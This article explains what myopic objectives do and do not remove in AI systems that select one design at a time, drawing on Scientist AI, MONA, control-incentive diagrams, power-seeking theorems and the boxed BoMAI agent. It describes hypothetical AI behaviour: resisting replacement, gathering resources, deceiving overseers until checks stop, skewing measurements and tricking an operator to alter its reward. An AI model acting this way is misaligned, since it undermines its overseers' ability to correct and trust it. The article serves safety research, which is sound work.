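# What a myopic objective removes, and what it leaves, in an AI system that picks one design at a time

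## How a system that picks one design works

Developers can use AI for research in two ways. They can build an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by planning, acting, observing the result and acting again. Or they can build something closer to an instrument, which scores possible experiments, molecules or programs, returns the best one and stops. Much of the concern about losing control of advanced AI is about agents, because a long-running goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and mislead anyone who might interfere. The instrument seems to have no such reason, because its objective, the quantity it maximises, covers only the choice at hand. Researchers call such an objective myopic.

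The system has two parts, a predictor and a selector. The predictor estimates how probable statements are, including statements about what a design would do if built. The selector uses those estimates to give each candidate design a score, then returns the design with the highest score. A design can be an experiment, a molecule, a program, a plan or a piece of text.

### One round

Suppose a laboratory wants a protein that breaks down plastic waste. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Even a short chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. A computer that had rated a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. The selector therefore can't rate every candidate. It rates some, changes the promising ones a little, rates those, and returns the best it has found.

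The laboratory starts by writing down what it wants as a statement that can be true or false, such as "this protein will break down half of a plastic sample within 30 days". The predictor returns a probability for each candidate the selector submits. The selector keeps the candidate with the highest probability and prints its sequence. People then make the protein and test it on a sample, which ends the round. Each complete round of choosing and scoring is an episode. Episodes are scored separately, so nothing that happens in next month's round adds to this month's score. The laboratory may well add the test result to the data for a later predictor, but the selector gets no credit for that.

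The score is a proxy for what the laboratory values, and the two can differ. A protein may score 0.97 and do nothing when tested because the predictor was wrong. Another may do exactly what the statement describes but be too expensive to be useful, because the statement left out the cost of making it.

### Two kinds of score

The probability that a protein works is a score of predicted performance. A laboratory that is still trying to understand its problem may want a different number, the expected information gain, which measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about some unknown. *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) gives the standard definition, which goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Write θ for the unknown, d for the design of the experiment and y for its outcome. Then

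EIG(d) = E[ H(θ) − H(θ | y, d) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the outcomes that the predictor expects from d. The chosen experiment is the one with the largest value.

Suppose, for example, that the best protein known so far is slow, and the laboratory has two theories about why. Either the pocket that grips the plastic is too narrow, or the protein falls apart when it gets warm. The predictor gives each theory a probability of one half, so there is one bit of uncertainty. There are three new designs to choose from.

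| Design | Chance of working if the pocket is at fault | Chance of working if heat is at fault | Predicted performance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider pocket and tougher frame | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 bits |
| Wider pocket only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.531 bits |
| Slightly wider pocket | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.029 bits |

In the second row, if the protein works, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the pocket theory from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.1. Either result leaves a 90–10 split between the theories, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The first design will probably work, but it is equally likely to work under both theories, so testing it cannot help to tell them apart. A selector that maximises performance therefore returns the first design, while one that maximises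 information returns the second, which has a 50% chance of failing.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the information gain from the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The information gain is then the expected improvement in the forecaster's score. It is also the mutual information between the unknown and the outcome, which is symmetric, so it also measures how much knowing the right theory would help to predict the outcome. An unpredictable outcome is therefore not enough to make a test informative. If the outcome is fifty-fifty under both theories, knowing the right theory would not make it any less uncertain, so the gain is zero.

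Both scores depend on the predictor's beliefs and on the question people chose to ask. If the protein is slow for a third reason that nobody wrote down, the figure of 0.531 bits is still correct for the question asked, but that question leaves out the real cause.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, the project of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first described it as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. The design has changed somewhat since. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), an overview, describes two learned components, an estimator and a generator.

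The estimator is a predictor in the sense above, because it takes a statement and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The generator supplies the hypotheses, lines of reasoning and questions worth asking that an estimator lacks. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce an occasional misleading argument, provided that the estimator judges each argument neutrally and the generator's output has to pass that judgement. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a weak but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful, untrusted prover.

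Much of the proposal concerns the estimator's training data. People write with purposes, and a model that learns to continue their text learns those purposes along with the facts. LawZero therefore proposes rewriting the data so that most sentences record who claimed what. If a company announces that its protein dissolves bottles in a week, the dataset records the announcement as a fact and leaves the estimator to judge the truth of the claim against other evidence. Training must also satisfy consequence invariance, which means that no update to the estimator depends on the effects of its answers on the world.

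The third component is ordinary code. The formal paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), calls it the Scaffold. It decides which questions to put to the estimator, which the paper calls the Predictor, and what to do with the answers. It also runs a guardrail. For each answer, the Scaffold obtains two further estimates: the probability of a listed harm if the answer is released, and the probability of the same harm if it is not. When the difference reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance of success, the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm from releasing that figure, and the Scaffold returns nothing.

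Any agency the system needs belongs in the Scaffold, where people can read it. Bengio and colleagues require every selection step outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, and a selector for plastic-eating proteins would be such a step. Their main theorem, which bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, covers only the Predictor behind its guardrail. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

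### What LawZero proposes for experiments

Fornasiere and colleagues write in the March 2026 overview that Scientist AI "neither performs experiments itself" nor desires new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. In a footnote, they imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average over both theories rather than look for an experiment to distinguish them, and users would have no way to give it a drive to do otherwise. For the slow protein, it would assign a probability of one half to the pocket explanation and one half to the heat explanation, and it would not suggest what to test next.

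*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., February 2025) also describes a research cycle in which the system proposes experiments and humans carry them out or simulate them. Since nobody can list all possible experiments, the paper proposes training a separate network, an experiment generator, to propose informative ones. The training data come from the predictor. The procedure samples a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory according to the probabilities the predictor currently assigns, then an outcome assuming that theory is correct. It uses the probabilities involved to compute how much the outcome would favour the theory. A second network learns from many such cases to estimate the information gain of any experiment directly, and its estimates are used to train the generator. The guardrail screens the proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments.

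This generator samples experiments with a probability that rises with the information gain, rather than always taking the maximum. How much it differs from a selector depends on the number of candidates. If the probability were proportional to the gain, the generator would pick the "wider pocket only" design from the table about 95 per cent of the time. If that design were among a million others as uninformative as the "slightly wider pocket", the generator would pick it about once in 55,000 draws, whereas a selector that rated them all would pick it every time. But changing a setting called the temperature can turn such samplers into approximate optimisers, according to a passage in the same paper on another use of the method.

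The two documents fit together better if the overview describes the core and the 2025 paper describes an application built around it. They are hard to reconcile as descriptions of a single machine, because a system with no channel for a drive to resolve uncertainty cannot also contain a network whose training rewards proposals that resolve it. The formal paper supports reading them as core and application. In it, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments and gather information. They reply that explicit code or people outside the system can do those things while the Predictor stays unchanged. The absence of goals is therefore a claim about the Predictor, and it does not automatically extend to whatever people attach to it.

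### From ratings to moves

The table rates three proteins, but choosing one also requires deciding which column matters and whether high or low is good. The selector specifies both. It is a very small piece of code, so it is easy to overlook when asking whether a system has goals.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that only learns to fit its observations is not. One critic objected that anyone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Such a classifier becomes a player as soon as people treat its outputs as moves, even if nothing inside the model changes.

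Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) in effect tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a neural network, with a standard classification loss, to predict which of 128 bands each estimate would fall into. The network never played a game during training. It learned to label positions and moves, much like the classifier that the overview counts as having no goal. To make it play, they added a rule that rates all legal moves and takes the one with the highest expected value. The other additions were small, such as some randomness in the opening moves and a workaround for repeated positions. The resulting player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the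 website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without any explicit search through future moves.

A win probability is a fact about a position and doesn't by itself contain a preference for winning, even though the labels come from Stockfish, which plays to win. If the rule took the lowest value instead of the highest, the same network would play to lose. Ruoss and colleagues do take the minimum in one version of their player, but there the network rates positions from the opponent's side, so the lowest value is the best move for the player.

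The critic's point has a limit, because adding a selector does not by itself make a system change its answers to bring about an outcome. A predictor's answer does not depend on what people intend to do with it. If the laboratory planned to burn every protein rated above 0.9, a predictor would still give the same ratings for what those proteins would do to plastic. An agent with the goal of breaking down plastic would change its ratings to get round the plan. With a selector, though, the design that reaches the laboratory is the one that ranked first on some score among the candidates compared.

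The chess player also shows that such a system needs little memory. The network's only input is the current board, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues needed the workaround for this reason. The system chooses each move afresh, but it bases the choice on an estimate of who will win the game, perhaps forty moves later.

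## What it means for an objective to be myopic

The chess player that Ruoss and colleagues built is myopic by the usual definition, because that definition concerns only the rule for selecting a move, not how much of the rest of the game the ratings reflect.

### The discount factor

The definition comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and changes so as to collect more reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, set the ordinary objective beside the myopic one. In the ordinary case, the program in situation s_i picks the action a that maximises

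r(s_i, a) + E[ γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T ].

Here r is the reward, T is the last step, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, everything in the brackets drops out and the objective is myopic, meaning that it includes only r(s_i, a), the reward for the present action.

Suppose the laboratory runs its selector this month and again next month. Protein A scores 0.80 and protein B scores 0.70, but testing B would teach the laboratory enough to raise next month's best score from 0.80 to 0.95. If γ is the weight on next month's score, A is worth 0.80 + 0.80γ over the two months and B is worth 0.70 + 0.95γ, so B is better when γ exceeds two thirds. A myopic selector has γ = 0, so it picks A. Setting γ to zero prevents the selector from giving up a good result now for knowledge as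 well as for later influence. The laboratory can make the selector pick B by using expected information gain as the score, because the value of learning is then part of the present reward.

An objective with a small but nonzero discount factor still gives future rewards some weight. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size, so a large enough reward will still outweigh the present one. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a cut-off, which counts rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and gives later ones no weight. Rewards beyond the cut-off still have some influence on today's choice. If the window is three steps long, the system has to anticipate tomorrow's choice when it makes today's, and tomorrow's window reaches one step further.

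### Objective, training and reasoning

The word "myopic" can describe the number that a procedure maximises, the way developers train a model, or the resulting model's reasoning. In myopic training, each update depends only on the reward for the step just taken. This doesn't limit what the model computes to produce its output. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, because it is easier to predict the next word with some idea of how the sentence will continue.

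In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger treat myopic reasoning as the property that matters. They call it myopic cognition and admit that nobody has a precise account of it. They distinguish the reward, which the training environment gives, from the utility, which the trained model internally maximises. They imagine a button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Pressing it is worth 1 − 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, so a model that maximises reward with γ = 0 will press it. But training might instead produce a model with the goal "do not press the button", which would pursue that goal entirely in the present and never press. A model with the goal of doing well in training would also be myopic, and could be dangerous. Xu and Hubinger think this last case unlikely, because such a goal is more complicated than most goals that developers train for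 and they see no path of small improvements that leads to it. They also point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, such as one that gives 1 to each action taken and 0 to the alternatives, so knowing that a model is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

Episodes are normally independent, so a far-sighted model gains nothing by looking past the end of one and may behave just like a myopic model. Good behaviour in ordinary training is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model the developers have. The button makes the difference visible because its reward carries across episodes.

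A selector written as explicit code avoids much of this difficulty. Its objective is the line that keeps the candidate with the highest score, and anyone can check that this line has no term for later rounds. With a trained selector, such as the experiment generator that LawZero proposed in 2025, people can read the training code but not what the network learned to compute. The explicit selector still depends on a trained part, because its scores come from the predictor. If the predictor had learned to skew its ratings to benefit later rounds, the selector's choices would be skewed too. The predictor's training therefore has to meet a separate condition, in addition to the check on the selector's code.

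### Consequence invariance

LawZero's condition is consequence invariance. As Bengio and colleagues state it, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of its answers. This includes both actual and forecast effects.

A system can have a discount factor of zero and still break this condition. Suppose the laboratory trains ten versions of its predictor, attaches the same selector to each, makes the proteins, and keeps the version whose proteins removed the most plastic. None of the ten systems gives any weight to later rounds, but the laboratory still selects among them by what their designs did in the world. If one version happens to favour proteins that make the instrument overstate how much plastic was removed, the laboratory will keep that version, even though nobody intended this and no selector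 planned it. After a hundred rounds, the tendency could be strong.

The laboratory can use the same measurements as data without harm. For example, it can add the fact that protein 14 removed 3 per cent of the sample to the dataset for a new training run. That run favours predictors that explain the result well, whether or not they helped cause it. Bengio and colleagues allow this use, but they do not allow developers to choose between versions by the errors each one made after release, because a predictor can also reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict.

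A zero discount removes the reward for later steps but keeps the reward for immediate effects. Consequence invariance removes both from the predictor's training. Neither property implies the other. For example, a planner that looks twenty rounds ahead could use a consequence-invariant predictor. Confusingly, Fornasiere and colleagues say that the training signal "must be myopic", meaning that it should concern only the accuracy of the answer to the present query.

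The formal definition uses a symmetry. Take possible futures that share a past and that the predictor's prior (its probabilities before seeing data) treats as equally likely, and swap their labels throughout. Call the swap σ, the predictor Q and the training objective J. Consequence invariance requires

J(Q) = J(σQ).

If J scored one of two equally accurate predictors higher because that predictor made a certain future happen, swapping the labels would reverse the ranking and the equation would not hold.

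Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number z moves up or down by 1 at each tick. The chance of moving up equals whatever probability the predictor announces, provided that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor could announce 3/4 whenever z is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above, which would keep z near 5 while the predictor stayed perfectly calibrated. Invariance forbids this. Swapping up and down is a legitimate relabelling, so a predictor that favours upward moves at 3 must favour downward moves equally at −3. Steering towards 5 would require favouring upward moves at both. Steering towards 0 requires favouring downward moves at 3 and upward moves at −3, which invariance permits. Invariance therefore protects only against steering towards targets that some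 relabelling would move, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require invariance of the training process rather than of every half-trained predictor, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors, and they say that invariance is difficult to test from behaviour.

### How far the choice looks and how far the score looks

Both conditions allow a score based on a design's effects any distance into the future. The horizon of the choice is how many of its own future choices the selector takes into account, which is zero for a myopic selector. The horizon of the score is how far into the future a design's effects count toward its score. People can set the two horizons separately.

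Suppose the laboratory now wants a bacterium that makes the plastic-eating protein inside a landfill. Strain A would remove 40 tonnes a year and die out after five years. Strain B would remove 10 tonnes a year for 30 years. If the score counts the first year, A wins by 40 tonnes to 10. If it counts 30 years, B wins by 300 to 200. Write d for the strain and m_t for the plastic removed in year t. The second selector returns the strain that maximises

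E[ m_1 + m_2 + … + m_30 | d ].

This sum looks like the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, but its terms are years in the life of one design rather than later choices by the selector. The selector makes one choice and gives no weight to next month's, so it is myopic by the definition above, but it has still picked the strain that lasts longest. A score with a long horizon favours designs that persist, including ones that people would struggle to remove.

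The wording of the score matters too. If it counts all the plastic that leaves the landfill over 30 years, it includes whatever next year's strain removes. A design whose success persuades the laboratory to run the selector again would then score higher because of the selector's later choices. This would happen even though the selector's code has no term for later rounds, because the predictor's forecast would include their effects. The laboratory can exclude those effects by counting only the tonnes removed by the strain being scored.

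### Ngo's objection

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that scoring actions by their predicted consequences restores much of what myopic training removes. Suppose an AI system sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait and give a high reward when a good reply arrives. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge immediately whether sending the email was a good move, which means predicting what it will lead to. Researchers call this forward-looking rating "approval".

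The best possible approval for an action is its true long-run value, usually written Q*(s, a) (a different Q from the predictor above). It is the immediate reward plus all the later reward that would follow from acting as well as possible. A system that maximises Q* one step at a time behaves exactly like one that maximises reward over the long run, and it needs to estimate the same distant consequences. The conversion also works the other way. Given any approval function M, define a reward

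R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Ordinary training on R has the same best behaviour as myopic training on M. On this view, setting γ to zero only moves the foresight from one term to another. If an overseer approves of actions according to how many berries they should eventually yield, the best-rated actions will include those that keep the berry-picking machine running.

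The chess player, for example, plays well by applying a myopic rule to long-run ratings. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, with ideal approval, their method finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the original long-run problem. They offer this as reassurance that myopic training need not reduce performance, but it also supports Ngo, because a system that matches the long-run optimum also matches its dangerous behaviour.

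They reply that it matters where the foresight comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a late reward reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, whether or not anyone understands why they worked. Approval reinforces a step only if the overseer can see in advance that it will help. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder. Human approval would probably never have taught it that move. In Go this limit is only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, the same limit stops a system from learning schemes that score well for reasons nobody can follow. Ideal approval would need an overseer who already knew the value of every action under the best possible policy, and no human knows this.

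The reply therefore depends on how people produce the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank several methods by safety. In one of the safest, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve the steps that would help them. In a riskier method, overseers rely on forecasts from a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, whose reasons they may not understand. In the riskiest, overseers let the whole sequence play out in the real world and base their approval on the final result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

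A selector that relies on a very capable predictor sits near the middle of that ranking. It may return a strain because the predictor forecasts that the strain will remove 300 tonnes of plastic by a route no biologist could trace. Ngo's objection is strong in this case and much weaker where people score only effects they can follow. But the long score restores foresight about the design's effects. It rewards keeping the selector running only if it also counts what the selector does later, as Q* does.

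### Hard cases

Whether a system is myopic also depends on what counts as one choice. Farquhar and colleagues say a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the next action could take into account.

By that rule a chatbot's reply is a single step, even if it is hundreds of tokens long, because nobody responds until it is finished. If developers reward each reply separately, a poor answer today earns no reward for bringing the user back tomorrow. This training is myopic about replies but not about tokens, since a reward for the whole reply also reinforces opening words that set up the ending. If the reward is the user's thumbs-up, training depends on the reply's effect on a person, so it is not consequence-invariant. If developers instead reward the length of the conversation and credit every reply with the total, each reply can earn reward by setting up the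 next, and the training is no longer myopic in any of these senses.

A 30-year plan written in one answer is a harder case. The selector makes one choice, so its horizon is as short as it can be. But if the plan also covers what to do in each situation that might arise, it is a complete policy, and picking the policy with the best predicted 30-year result is the same optimisation that ordinary reinforcement learning attempts. Myopia then removes nothing from the search, because the design contains all the later decisions. The practical difference is that people carry out the plan and can stop in year two. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for overseers to judge accurately, and safely smaller than a step that could do unacceptable harm. They add that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severe.

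A batch of 50 experiments is one choice if the laboratory fixes all 50 before any results come back. If it runs them one after another and picks each after seeing the last result, there are 50 choices, and a myopic selector will never run an uninformative experiment merely to make a later one possible. When choosing a batch, it can include an experiment that is useful only alongside the others. For example, a control sample with no protein gives no information by itself about why the protein is slow, but it makes the other 49 results interpretable, so a selector would include it if it rated whole batches for information rather than single experiments. Choosing 50 experiments from 1,000 candidates in a single myopic step also means choosing among about 10^85 possible batches.

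## The incentives a myopic objective removes

However many candidates a myopic selector compares within one choice, it gives no weight to the choices that come after. This takes away its reason to do several things that people fear from long-running agents. The argument has four steps:

1. The selector returns the design with the highest value on its objective, and nothing else affects the choice.
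2. Staying in operation, holding more resources and having people's trust can raise that value only by raising the scores of later choices.
3. A myopic objective gives the scores of later choices no weight.
4. The selector therefore has no reason to prefer a design because it leads to any of these things.

If the selector is explicit code, people can check steps 1 and 3 by reading it. Step 2 is a claim about the world. It is false if the score counts what later rounds achieve, as with the landfill total that included next year's strain. It is also false if extra resources or trust can help before the present choice is over.

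### What each behaviour would gain

Suppose the laboratory plans to replace its selector next month. The selector's objective counts all its future rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, and the predictor forecasts a score of 10 in each. The rounds it would lose are worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 90 points today. A design that kept the selector in service, perhaps a protein that only the selector's software could refine, would beat an ordinary design scoring 10 even if it had no effect on plastic. With a discount factor of zero, the lost rounds are worth nothing, so the useless protein scores 0 and the selector picks the ordinary design.

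Resources work in the same way, but the payoff is better scores in later rounds rather than the rounds themselves. Say that an honest design scores 10. Another scores 9 but wins the selector more computers, which let it compare more candidates and add 1 point to its score in each of the next ten rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, the second design is worth

9 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 14.9,

so it wins. At zero it is worth 9 and loses. The break-even point is just above one half, but that figure depends on how useful the computers are. If they added 10 points a round instead of 1, the second design would win at any discount factor above about 0.09.

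Deception across time also sacrifices current score for later score. Suppose the laboratory will let the selector control its robots directly once it has returned twenty modest, easily checked proteins in a row. If controlling the robots would raise later scores, a far-sighted selector has a reason to return modest proteins even when it has found a much better one. Doing so makes it look harmless, and it can score higher after people have stopped checking.

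*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. Xu and Hubinger treat not pressing it as a stand-in for deception, because both give up reward now for more reward later. They therefore want a system that reliably presses the button, even though pressing leaves it 9 points worse off over the two episodes. A myopic reward-maximiser presses it unless it reasons that its choice is linked to the choices of similar systems in other episodes.

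The argument holds even if the predictor can forecast exactly how a run of modest proteins would lead to control of the robots, because that forecast doesn't affect which design the myopic selector picks. But the argument covers only deception that brings a benefit later. A myopic objective still rewards a misleading answer that gets a higher rating now.

### Control incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to do this kind of analysis with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the decision, nodes for the quantities that make up the objective, and nodes for other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects.

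One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system has an instrumental control incentive over those opinions, meaning a reason to influence them, if changing them alone would change the expected number of clicks. The changed opinions must be ones the user would have held after seeing different posts.

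Write U for the objective, X for the variable in question and X_d for the value that X would take under decision d. U with the subscript X_d is the objective when X takes that value and the actual decision stays in place. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U_{X_d} | observations ] ≠ E[ U | observations ].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the objective, and rules it out otherwise. A path does not guarantee an incentive, and the diagram cannot show how strong one would be.

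In the diagram, this month's design affects the number of computers, which affects next month's score. If the objective includes next month's score, the path from the design through the computers reaches the objective, and the selector can have a control incentive over the computers. If the objective is only this month's score, the path ends at a score outside the objective. The arrow from the design to the computers remains, because a design can lead to more computers even if nothing rewards that.

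Farquhar and colleagues use the same test to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with their myopic method, in which an overseer adds approval to the immediate reward. They draw the present state s_i as an effect of the present action a_i. In the ordinary case, the path

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

connects the action to every later reward. The system therefore has a control incentive over all states and rewards from the present step to the last. In the myopic case, later rewards are not part of the objective for this action and do not lead to anything that is. Only two paths are left, from the action through the present state to the immediate reward and to the approval. Their Theorem 3.1 concludes that a myopic system has control incentives over the present state, the present reward and the present approval, but over no later state or reward. Their training experiments fit this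 analysis.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove an incentive by changing what the objective measures. They reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, so the user's changed opinions have no path to the objective. The laboratory's selector already works like this, since the predictor produces the score before anyone makes the protein. By the formal test, the selector has no control incentive over the real landfill.

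That result offers limited reassurance, because a selector with an accurate forecast can still choose designs for their real effects. Everitt and colleagues warn of this in the recommender example, where the prediction must be about the original user and exclude clicks that come from changing the user's opinions. Similarly, a missing arrow does not help the laboratory if the predictor's forecast adds the benefits to later rounds back into the score.

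### Power-seeking as the discount factor falls

The laboratory examples assume a particular objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what happens across many possible objectives. They define the power of a position as how well a system starting there could do, on average, over a range of reward functions. For a position s and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

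POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the best achievable discounted total starting from s, and E averages over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the system gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front puts totals for different discount factors on the same scale.

In a simple example, a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to a shutdown room that the robot can never leave. The right door leads to a corridor with two further rooms, and the robot can stay forever in whichever it chooses. Each of these four places has a random reward between 0 and 1. The shutdown room has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Neither figure depends on the discount factor.

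The chance that the right door is the better choice is 1/2 + γ/6, where γ is the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, only the room where the robot ends up matters, and the best of the three possible final rooms is behind the right door two times out of three. When γ is 0, only the place immediately behind each door matters, so the chance is one half. If the corridor led to 99 rooms instead of two, the chance would be 99 per cent for γ near 1 and still 50 per cent for γ = 0.

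In this example, a zero discount removes the robot's tendency to avoid shutdown, but the robot still avoids shutdown half the time, because in those cases the corridor happens to have the higher reward. The corridor also gives the robot as much power as before.

Turner and colleagues make the same observation about a discount factor of zero. When rewards are random and independent, a policy that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to prefer either direction. They also prove that if one action leaves open a copy of all the options that another does, plus at least one more worth having, then under some conditions on the environment's layout, the action with more options tends to be optimal at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. In such environments, making a system less far-sighted does not remove this tendency unless the discount factor reaches zero.

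Turner and colleagues prove their best-known result, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, only for a discount factor of 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. Power changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that gains power at 1 also gains it at values close enough to 1. They conjecture that optimal policies at these values tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their results concern optimal policies in finite environments that the system can fully observe. They also count how many reward functions favour an action, whereas developers choose reward functions on purpose. They say their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

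*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal policies for systems with a discount factor near zero might still tend to accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted ones accumulate long-term power. In a system that acts many times a minute, even options that are useful for only the next few steps could cause trouble.

### An agent in a sealed room

A discount factor of zero rules out even a useful two-step plan. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that plans over many steps but counts no reward after the episode ends. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the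 door, the episode ends before the door moves, and all remaining steps get a reward of 0.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its total reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the reward for that episode. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't help it, though gaining power inside might. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) calls an agent unambitious when affecting the outside world is not instrumentally useful to it.

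For this to work, the agent also has to believe that outside events can't change its reward. BoMAI learns its model of the world from experience, and it could learn that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains, rather than the number the operator types. Both models fit all its experience as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If it learned the memory-cell model, it might try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that would later alter the cell. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues warn that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not guarantee that the agent will behave nicely.

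Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory use more. Safe models can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, so they should need less memory than models that track how outside events might change the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than a true model. They then prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only safe models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

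There is some indirect evidence for the assumption. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. The theorem also does not specify how long "eventually" might be. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run in practice, so it is useful only for showing that a capable planner need not seek power over the world.

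An explicit selector doesn't have to infer its reward, because its code defines the score. But its designs have effects outside the computer, because the laboratory runs the selector in order to make what it returns, whereas BoMAI's operator can ignore a suspicious answer.

### Indifference is not aversion

A myopic selector has no reason either to gather resources for later or to avoid gathering them. Suppose the design that wins more computers scored 10 instead of 9, tying with the honest design. A detail of the code, such as which design the selector rated first, would then decide between them. If the design that wins more computers scored 10.1, the selector would choose it even at a discount factor of zero, and would gain the computers despite giving them no value.

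If the candidates are programs, those that claim more computers may well give better answers, so choosing the best answer each round might often mean choosing the programs that claim the most computers. The formal definition of a control incentive excludes such side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way without there being an incentive to control it. The number of computers could therefore rise every round even if there is no control incentive over it.

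Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method comes with no guarantee, even with perfect optimisation, because a myopic system can take the first step of a harmful plan if that step happens to bring high immediate reward. The next step may then bring high immediate reward too. They also show that less foresight doesn't always reduce long-run reward. In one small example, a system that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, the best possible, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

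They argue that finding a harmful plan by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, because plans that look good over a long period but are actually bad are hard to find in the real world. This is convincing for elaborate schemes, in which many steps have to fit together, but less so for a simple advantage such as extra computers, which many ordinary designs could bring.

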